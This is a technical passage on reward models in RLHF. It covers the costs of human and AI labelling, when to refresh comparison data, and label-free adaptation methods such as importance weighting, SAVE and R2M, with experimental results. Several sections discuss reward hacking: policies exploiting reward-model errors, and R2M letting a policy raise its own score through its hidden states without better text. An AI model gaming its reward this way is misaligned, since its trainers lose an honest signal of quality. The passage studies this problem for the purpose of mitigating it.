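For each pair, an AI judge processes a 250-token prompt, 250 tokens of instructions and two responses totaling 1,000 tokens. That is 1,500 tokens per pair, or 75 million for all 50,000 pairs. The reward model also processes 75 million tokens in one pass through the data, because the prompt is included with each response.

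The label prices below are Lambert's estimates. The others are assumptions: $1 to $10 per million generated tokens, and $3 an hour for a GPU that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so an 8-billion-parameter reward model needs

$$\frac{6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (75 \times 10^6)}{4 \times 10^{14}} = 9{,}000 \text{ seconds, or } 2.5 \text{ GPU-hours}.$$

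| Cost | Quantity | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating responses | 50 million tokens | $1–10 per million | $50–500 |
| Human labels | 50,000 | $1–10 each | $50,000–500,000 |
| AI labels, instead of human ones | 50,000 | Under $0.01 each | Under $500 |
| Retraining the reward model | 2.5 GPU-hours | $3 per hour | About $8 |

When a developer uses human labels, they make up at least 99% of the cost. Lambert gives "$10+" as the upper figure, so specialist annotators such as doctors could push the total well above $500,000.

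The AI estimate uses GPT-4o, an old model, as its example. One cent for 1,500 tokens is $6.67 per million, so a judge with a higher price would exceed the estimate, and one that reasons before answering might too. If it wrote 1,000 tokens per pair, it would generate another 50 million tokens, as many as the responses themselves. Showing each pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first answer, would double the number of tokens read to 150 million.

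Developers sometimes pay several people to label the same pair, which multiplies their largest expense. Nie and colleagues tested whether this is necessary by collecting three labels for each pair. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair was 71.0% accurate on pairs where all three annotators agreed. A model trained only on unanimous pairs reached 70.9%, so one label per pair was enough for training. For testing, however, single labels were so noisy that they barely distinguished trained reward models from an untrained one.

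Retraining the policy adds to the cost. A run the size of Baldo and colleagues' generates 102,400 responses, which at 500 tokens each is about as much text as the 50,000 pairs. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the most reliable method restarted the policy in every round, so four rounds took four full runs. Training the reward model also takes longer if it includes all the old pairs. With 50,000 new pairs per round, the reward model processes 500,000 pairs over four rounds, which takes 25 GPU-hours and costs about $75.

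Human labelling also takes time. At two minutes each, 50,000 comparisons take 1,667 hours, or about a week for 50 people working 35 hours each. If the developer keeps training the policy during that week, the labels will be for responses from an outdated version. An AI judge can label the pairs in parallel and could finish within hours.

### What carries over to the next policy

Older pairs remain useful after the policy has changed. After training on three further batches, Nie and colleagues' reward model was 74.2% accurate on its September pairs, up slightly from 72.5% for the original September model. They credit their nearly constant annotation guidelines, which kept old and new labels from contradicting each other. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used all its available preference data for reward models but only the latest batches for DPO. This fits the difference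 between the two methods explained earlier.

Foreign pairs can still be worth keeping. The Llama 2 team started with public datasets while it waited for its own labels. It expected its reward models to need only Llama 2's responses, but it saw no harm from the public pairs and kept them in the mixture. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained on pairs written almost entirely by 52-billion-parameter models could be useful for policies more than fifty times smaller, although the smallest policies were less stable in training.

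A developer can usually reuse single-turn prompts. In a conversation, the prompt includes the policy's earlier replies, so it can become outdated as the policy changes. Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model on conversations with either its latest version or earlier ones. In a test with users, training on recent conversations led to 10.6% more engagement per active user than training on older ones, and a 1.6% higher score on their measure of how many users engaged. Only the prompts used in reinforcement learning differed, so the result supports refreshing conversations even when the reward model stays the same. Prompts can also become too easy, and Meta made its annotators' prompts more complex as Llama 3 improved.

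### Tests and reference answers

A reference answer or software test can label responses from any later policy. In Choudhury's experiment, the game reported whether the agent had completed its task, so new training data required more rollouts but no annotators. For mathematics problems with known answers, the budget for 50,000 pairs covers only generation and retraining, about $60 to $510. Software tests add some computing time.

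The saving shrinks as the policy improves, because a pair is useful only if one response passes and the other fails. If each response passes with probability $p$, the share of useful pairs is $2p(1-p)$. That share is 50% when the policy passes half the time but only 18% when it passes 90% of the time. At 18%, the developer would need to generate about 278,000 pairs to get 50,000 useful ones. That would cost $278 to $2,780, still far less than human labels would cost. Long agent tasks can cost much more, since each attempt may take many actions and the policy has to process its history again before each one.

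When tests take so few resources to run, a developer might not need a reward model in training. It is still useful for judging unfinished work, as Choudhury's does, and for choosing among answers after deployment, when no reference answer exists.

### When regeneration pays

Matched comparisons are more expensive only if the foreign ones already have labels. In the medical experiment described earlier, GPT-4.1 labelled 5,000 new pairs from each source, so the matched pairs cost no more to label than the Gemini pairs, and they produced a win rate 4.4 points higher. A developer who already had the labelled Gemini pairs would have paid under $50 to label the matched pairs at Lambert's AI rate, or $5,000 to $50,000 with human annotators. The gain is small and uncertain, but it easily justifies the AI price. Paying human annotators makes sense mainly for a product with many users or a task where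 AI judges are unreliable.

A partial refresh may provide most of the benefit. In the earlier Pythia experiment, replacing half of the foreign pairs with matched ones recovered nearly three-quarters as much accuracy as replacing all of them. If the same held here, 25,000 new human labels would bring most of the improvement and save $25,000 to $250,000 compared with a full refresh. That experiment compared foreign pairs with matched ones, not old pairs with new, so the result might not hold for a stale dataset.

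Before paying for a full round, a developer can run the 500-pair test described earlier on the current policy for 1% of the cost. Low accuracy may mean that the reward model is out of date, or that the policy's responses have improved and are harder to tell apart, which regenerating comparisons won't change. Bai and colleagues' final reward model had trained on all three of their sources, yet it was 74% accurate on pairs from the initial model and only 67% on pairs from the later policies. A pilot batch of 5,000 labels can help distinguish the two explanations. If retraining on most of the batch clearly raises accuracy on the rest, more fresh labels will probably help. If accuracy hardly changes, the money may be better spent on a larger reward model or more careful annotators.

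For best-of-N selection, a developer can usually wait longer before collecting new comparisons, because the policy's parameters don't change. Choosing the best of 16 responses moves the output only 1.8 nats from the original policy, whereas the first-round policy in Wolf and colleagues' experiment collapsed beyond about 200 nats. New comparisons are more useful when reinforcement learning runs for a long time, when the reward score rises without any improvement on outside tests, or when the developer switches to a new base model. With human annotators, each new round of comparisons can cost as much as the first dataset did, so developers have a strong reason to look for ways to adapt a reward model without new labels.

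## Can a reward model be fitted to a new policy without new labels?

Methods that adapt a reward model without new labels often produce better policies, but it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the reward model fitting the policy better. One approach gives more weight to old comparisons whose responses resemble the policy's current ones. Others use the reward model to label the policy's new responses, or give the reward model the policy's internal activity as input.

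### Reweighting the old comparisons

A reward model trained on an earlier policy's pairs may fit the current policy's pairs worse than it could. Importance weighting is meant to fix this by weighting each old pair by how likely the current policy would be to write it. Ackermann and colleagues call their version off-policy corrected reward modelling.

Let $\mu$ be the model that wrote the pairs and $\pi$ the current policy. The probability of a labelled pair is the probability of the prompt, times the probabilities of the two responses, times the probability that the annotator picks the winner. Changing the writer changes only the response probabilities. Everything else cancels when one total is divided by the other, which leaves the weight

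$$w(x, y_w, y_l) = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\mu(y_w \mid x)\,\mu(y_l \mid x)}.$$

If the policy writes one response three times as often as $\mu$ did and the other half as often, the pair's weight is 1.5. The reweighted loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mu}\Big[w(x, y_w, y_l)\,\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The average uses only old pairs, but it equals the ordinary loss on pairs from the current policy. With unlimited data, minimising it gives the reward model that best fits the current policy.

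In principle the weights change after every policy update, and retraining the reward model that often would take too much compute. Ackermann and colleagues therefore work in stages:

1. Train a reward model on pairs from the starting policy, all with equal weight.
2. Train the policy with PPO on 100,000 responses.
3. Compute each pair's weight under the current policy, and train a new reward model on the same pairs and labels with those weights.
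4. Make the current policy the reference for the KL penalty, reset PPO's value model and optimiser, and train the policy on another 100,000 responses.

Steps 3 and 4 then repeat, so a three-stage run reweights the pairs twice. The reference moves because a reweighted reward model should be most accurate near the current policy rather than the starting one.

The policies in the experiments summarised Reddit posts or answered short chatbot requests. A gold reward model labelled about 278,000 pairs for each starting policy, then judged how often the trained policy's response beat a reference response.

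| Task and policy | Before RL | PPO | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B (GRPO, not PPO) | 27.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

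The three-stage method beat ordinary training in all six settings, by 3 to 28 points. The Pythia 1B summarisation figures are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for the three-stage method. The other results each come from a single run. With GPT-4.1 nano instead of the gold model as labeller and judge, the three-stage method raised Pythia 1B's win rate on summaries from 57.0% to 70.4%. The extra reward models lengthened training from 549 to 653 minutes on eight GPUs, a small burden compared with collecting human labels.

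### Are the weights large enough to matter?

In these results, the procedure works as a whole, but the weights may contribute little. Full importance weights are impractical for text because small differences in token probability multiply over a response. If the policy gives each token of a 300-token response a probability 2% higher than $\mu$ does, the ratio for the response is $1.02^{300}$, or about 380. For a pair of such responses, the ratio is about 145,000, so a few pairs could dominate the loss. If the logarithms of the weights followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, the 278,000 pairs would carry about as much information as 34 equally weighted ones.

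Ackermann and colleagues avoid this by raising each weight to the power 0.001, which turns 145,000 into about 1.01. They also add some of the policy's own probability to the denominator, which caps the ratio at 10 and the final weight at about 1.002. Weights can still fall below 1, but two weights differ by 10% only if their original ratios differ by a factor of more than $10^{41}$.

Flattening the weights removes almost all of the correction for the flaw from the previous section, which spread from one response in 10,000 to 23% of them. Only about ten of the 50,000 old pairs contain exactly one flawed response. Full weights would give each of those ten a weight of about 1,770, so together they would make up more than a third of the loss and could correct the reward model's mistake. After flattening, each has a weight of at most 1.01, so they do almost no more to correct the mistake than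 they would without weighting.

An ablation on Pythia 1B summaries, with one run per row, separates some of the other changes.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, resetting the value model and optimiser | 60.0% |
| PPO, moving the KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model gained 7.9 points, compared with 12.1 for the three-stage method and 9.0 for the two-stage method. The remaining 4.2 or 1.1 points may come from the weights or from retraining. A reward model retrained on the same data can make different mistakes, so a policy that has learned to exploit the first one would lose some of its advantage. Ackermann and colleagues didn't report a run that retrained the reward model with equal weights, which would have separated the effect of the weights from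 that of retraining.

They did vary the power. With two stages, win rates were 74.3% at 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, compared with 64.4% for PPO. At 0.03, the pair in the earlier example has a weight of 1.43 instead of 1.01, so the weighting is no longer negligible, but the policy was no better. The win rates vary by 4.3 points without a trend, which is about the size of the gain that remained in the ablation.

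Retraining the reward model after fewer policy updates gave worse final results. This also fits poorly with the theory, because more frequent retraining should keep the reward model closer to the policy. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that the results were worse because PPO's value model restarts at each stage and is inaccurate for about the first 20,000 responses. Shorter intervals between retraining did help in the Google DeepMind experiment described earlier, where the researchers collected fresh comparisons.

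Full weights did work in the toy problem with points on a plane, where the policy came close to the best possible reward in three stages. The theory therefore holds where the probabilities are easy to handle, but the language-model experiments barely test it.

### Moving the reference without retraining

A follow-up paper, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), measures the effect of moving the reference while the reward model stays fixed. On the same summarisation task, now with GRPO, moving the reference raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B, from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B, and from 54.1% to 70.2% for Qwen 2.5 0.5B.

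Both Pythia results are higher than those of the full correction method a year earlier, but the later experiments used a different algorithm, and moving the reference this way takes many more training steps. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, by contrast, the correction method had raised the win rate from 80.5% to 89.6%, while moving the reference alone left it almost unchanged, at 82.0% compared with 82.5% without the move. Retraining the reward model may have helped that policy, with or without the weights. On chatbot prompts, moving the reference raised the win rate by 0.5 points for the smallest of three Qwen policies and lowered it by 0.5 and 3.6 points for the other two.

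The size of the Pythia gains is surprising, because moving the reference should do no more than weaken the KL penalty. By the solution given earlier, the best policy after one stage is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Using that policy as the next reference gives

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta} \times e^{r/\beta} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{2r/\beta},$$

which is the best policy for a penalty half as strong. But when the researchers tried a range of weaker penalties, none matched the moved reference. The difference must come from the path that training takes, since the best policy is the same in both cases.

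Their explanation is that long training after the reward has levelled off moves the policy to a flat region, where small changes to its parameters barely change the score. They assume that the true reward changes smoothly between similar responses, so a sharp jump in the learned score must be a mistake. A policy in a flat region encounters fewer of these jumps. In a run with Pythia 1B, the reward model's loss on the policy's current responses fell late in each stage. The reward model hadn't changed, so the policy had moved to responses that the reward model scored more accurately.

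Ackermann and colleagues produce the same effect directly by subtracting a multiple of the squared length of the policy's gradient from the training objective, with no KL penalty. On chatbot prompts, this raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy's win rate to 59.2%, compared with 52.8% with an ordinary KL penalty and 49.2% with a moved reference. The supporting theorem applies to policies that choose points in a continuous space, not text. The researchers acknowledge that the method could also favour a region where the scores are flat but wrong.

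### When a foreign model wrote the responses

Importance weighting is hardest to use on responses from closed foreign models, where a correction would be most useful. The formula needs the probability that the generating model assigned to each response. A developer can compute this for an earlier version of its own policy, but closed foreign models rarely provide it. Without it, the developer can't tell how common a response is for that model.

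If the foreign model has open weights, the developer can compute its probabilities for each response, but the weights assigned to pairs can still be extremely large. In the earlier example of a 200-token answer, where each token is 10% more likely under the policy than under the foreign model, a pair has a weight of about $4 \times 10^{16}$. Raising that weight to the power 0.001 reduces it to 1.04. The developer also needs to know the sampling settings used to generate the response, since a lower temperature changes the probabilities.

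Weighted preference optimisation, a variant of DPO, weights each response by its probability under the policy, without dividing by its probability under the model that wrote it. Ackermann and colleagues show that this is correct only if the model that wrote the responses was equally likely to produce every response, which is not true of any language model. They consider it a reasonable fallback when that model's probabilities are unknown. In their experiments, it beat ordinary DPO in three of six settings and did worse in the other three.

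### Labels from agreement between responses

Another approach is to sample new responses from the policy and label them automatically, which doesn't require probabilities from the model that wrote the existing responses. Lang, Huang and Li (2024) introduced an early version in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*. They first train a reward model and a policy in the usual way. The better of their two methods then samples ten responses to each prompt and groups those that mean the same thing, using a small language model to check whether two responses imply each other.

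If at least half of the responses fall into one group, the method takes the highest-scoring member as the winner and a random response from outside the group as the loser. A new reward model trains on these pairs and the original human-labeled ones, and is then used to train a new policy, starting again from the fine-tuned model. The method assumes that the most common answer is probably right. That is reasonable for a question about synonyms of "tenacious" but not for an open-ended request, such as describing one's day in five words. Prompts for which no group contains half of the responses tend to be open-ended.

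With a LLaMA-7B policy, the win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 46.8% to 50.2% on 805 prompts with a simulated judge, and from 55.1% to 57.4% with human judges. The labels were poor, agreeing with the simulated annotator on 59% of pairs, compared with 56% for labels based on the original reward model's scores and 50% for guessing. The winning responses were also longer than the losing ones, averaging 510 characters against 449, so the pairs may have trained the reward model to favour length.

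Lang and colleagues' other method creates no labels. It trains the reward model to keep only the information that two of the policy's responses to the same prompt share. This raised the simulated win rate to 49.1%, although discarding the differences seems risky for a model that has to tell such responses apart.

The labelling method did worse in the 2025 comparison by Ackermann and colleagues. On Reddit summaries it reached 57.1% with Pythia 1B, below PPO's 62.9%, and its three runs had a standard deviation of 9.7 points. With Qwen 2.5 1.5B it trailed PPO by 7.7 points on summaries and 5.3 on chatbot prompts. It beat PPO only on chatbot prompts with Pythia 1B, by 2.3 points. The comparison may be unfair to the method, because Ackermann and colleagues had to write their own version of the code, and on summaries they trained it on 200,000 responses and PPO on 300,000. But agreement also seems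 a weak guide to summary quality, because several summaries can leave out the same important detail.

### Labels from the reward model's own scores

SAVE, from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), *The Flip Side of RLHF*, dispenses with agreement and uses the reward model's scores as labels throughout reinforcement learning. It adds a second output to the reward model, $V(x)$, which predicts the average score of the policy's responses to a prompt. At each training step the policy writes 16 responses per prompt, and each gets an advantage,

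$$a(x, y) = r(x, y) - V(x).$$

SAVE labels a response good if its advantage is zero or more and bad if it is negative. It ignores responses whose advantage is too close to zero. By default, a response needs an absolute advantage of at least 1.1 at the start, and this threshold falls to zero halfway through training. SAVE also skips any prompt whose remaining responses are all good or all bad.

The reward model then trains to score the good set $Y^+$ above $V(x)$ and the bad set $Y^-$ below it, by minimising

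$$-\frac{1}{|Y^+|}\sum_{y \in Y^+} \log \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{V(x)} + \sum_{y' \in Y^+} e^{r(x,y')}} \;-\; \log \frac{e^{V(x)}}{e^{V(x)} + \sum_{y \in Y^-} e^{r(x,y)}}.$$

The first term also pulls the good responses' scores together, because the term is lowest when they are equal. After this update, SAVE moves $V(x)$ towards the new average score and trains the policy on the new scores.

Wang and colleagues started from a public 3-billion-parameter reward model and tested it on six benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy with two policies supplying the responses.

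| Reward model | Qwen2.5-3B policy | Qwen3-4B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| More training on existing labelled pairs | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Trained on the highest- against the lowest-scoring response | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| SAVE, with the group's actual mean score in place of $V(x)$ | 69.0 | 68.6 |
| SAVE, with the policy frozen | 76.4 | 76.5 |
| SAVE | 76.7 | 77.3 |

The gain from 76.0 to 77.3 is the best of six results with different policies and reinforcement learning algorithms. The lowest of the six was 76.4, the same score as more training on the old labels produced. The benchmarks also test responses from many other models, so the scores show that the reward model became slightly more accurate in general, but not that it fitted its policy better.

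### What can a reward model learn from its own labels?

Wang and colleagues argue that the new information comes from the policy's choice of responses. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates, so the policy keeps producing examples that expose the reward model's weaknesses. They prove that, under three conditions, a policy update that raises the reward also raises the reward model's training loss, which leaves errors for further training to correct.

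The first condition is that the update moves the policy towards responses with larger scoring errors. The second is that the reward model's loss rises with those errors, and the third is that the KL penalty doesn't outweigh this effect. The second is the hardest to accept, because the loss uses the reward model's own labels. In the earlier example, the reward model gives 2 extra points for a certain flaw. A flawed response that is otherwise average therefore has an advantage of about 2, and SAVE labels it good even though that advantage comes from the reward model's error. If the same group contains a clearly low-scoring response, the prompt stays in the training data, and training raises the flawed response's score when it should lower it.

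Letting the policy change, rather than freezing it, added 0.3 points with Qwen2.5 and 0.8 with Qwen3, so newer responses do seem to be more useful. But they can't add evidence about what people prefer, because the reward model computes each label from what it has already learned.

Such labels can still make a reward model more consistent. In one example from the paper, the policy has to name the topic of a passage and answers "Color cinematography" in one response and "Color motion-picture photography" in another. Both are correct, but the reward model scores them 7.47 and 7.72. Training on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses would widen that gap and teach the reward model to score answers by their wording. SAVE predicts an average score of 5.38 for the prompt, so it labels both answers good and pulls their scores together.

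This may also explain why using the group's actual mean was so damaging. Unless all the scores are equal, some responses fall below the mean and are treated as "bad", even if all 16 are correct. $V(x)$ depends only on the prompt and can lie below all 16 scores, in which case SAVE skips the prompt. Much of the method's success may therefore come from leaving out misleading comparisons.

The downstream results are more encouraging. The table shows the Qwen3-4B policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts for judges' preference for long answers, and its win rate on Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts.

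| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 50.0% | 31.9% |
| GRPO with the original reward model | 51.7% | 30.2% |
| GRPO with SAVE updating the reward model | 53.3% | 33.5% |
| GRPO with the finished SAVE reward model, frozen | 54.2% | 33.9% |

On Arena-Hard, the policy trained with the improved reward model scored 33.9%, compared with 30.2% for the policy trained with the original. The gain over the starting policy was only 2.0 points, because training with the original reward model had made the policy worse. The best policy was trained with a frozen reward model. If the main benefit came from following the policy as it changed, updating the reward model throughout training should have worked better, although the frozen model had the advantage of being fully improved from the first step.

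SAVE raised training time from 26 to 29 hours and peak memory from 50 to 62 gigabytes. None of the experiments described here compares a label-free method with a reward model retrained on newly labelled responses from the current policy, so they don't show how much of the benefit of new labels the label-free methods achieve.

### Giving the reward model the policy's hidden states

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, which gives the reward model the policy's last-layer hidden states as well as the usual text. A hidden state is the vector a language model computes for a token in a given layer. Huang and colleagues chose this input because they found that, in a policy's deeper layers, hidden states were more alike between two preferred or two rejected responses than between a preferred response and a rejected one.

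An added attention module picks out the useful parts of the hidden states and combines them with the reward model's own representation of the response. The hidden states have little influence at first and gain weight during training. After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and trains the reward model on these preference pairs, with an extra term that widens the gaps between scores. Only the attention module and the final scoring layer change, so the updates need little compute.

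With RLOO as the algorithm, R2M raised Llama 3 8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5%. On Reddit summaries, it raised Pythia 2.8B's win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%. When Huang and colleagues trained the scoring layer without hidden states, the Llama policy reached only 31.0%, and the summarisation policy fell to 66.9%. They attribute the weaker results to the training labels, which come from the original reward model's own scores. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the Llama result to 25.4%, so the hidden states contribute something.

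That contribution may have little to do with following the policy. On UltraFeedback's test pairs, which the policy didn't write, the reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with hidden states from a Qwen policy and to 78.6% with those from Llama. This suggests that R2M benefits from having a second language model process the text, whoever wrote it. Using hidden states from a frozen copy of the starting policy would test this, because the copy would still process the text but provide no information about later changes to the policy. Huang and colleagues' ablations use noise, an untrained attention module and simpler losses instead.

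R2M gives the policy another way to influence its own reward. Two policies can receive different scores for the same response, so reinforcement learning could favour hidden states that raise the score without improving the text. The final policies did better on outside tests, which suggests that this wasn't a serious problem in these runs.

Wang and colleagues ran R2M as a baseline for SAVE, with a smaller reward model, and found smaller gains. R2M raised the Qwen3-4B policy's length-controlled win rate from 51.7% to 52.0% and its Arena-Hard result from 30.2% to 32.6%. Both teams tested Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO. Wang and colleagues found a length-controlled gain of 1.1 points, compared with 3.1 in Huang and colleagues' experiment, and a drop in the Arena-Hard result from 2.2% to 1.9%.
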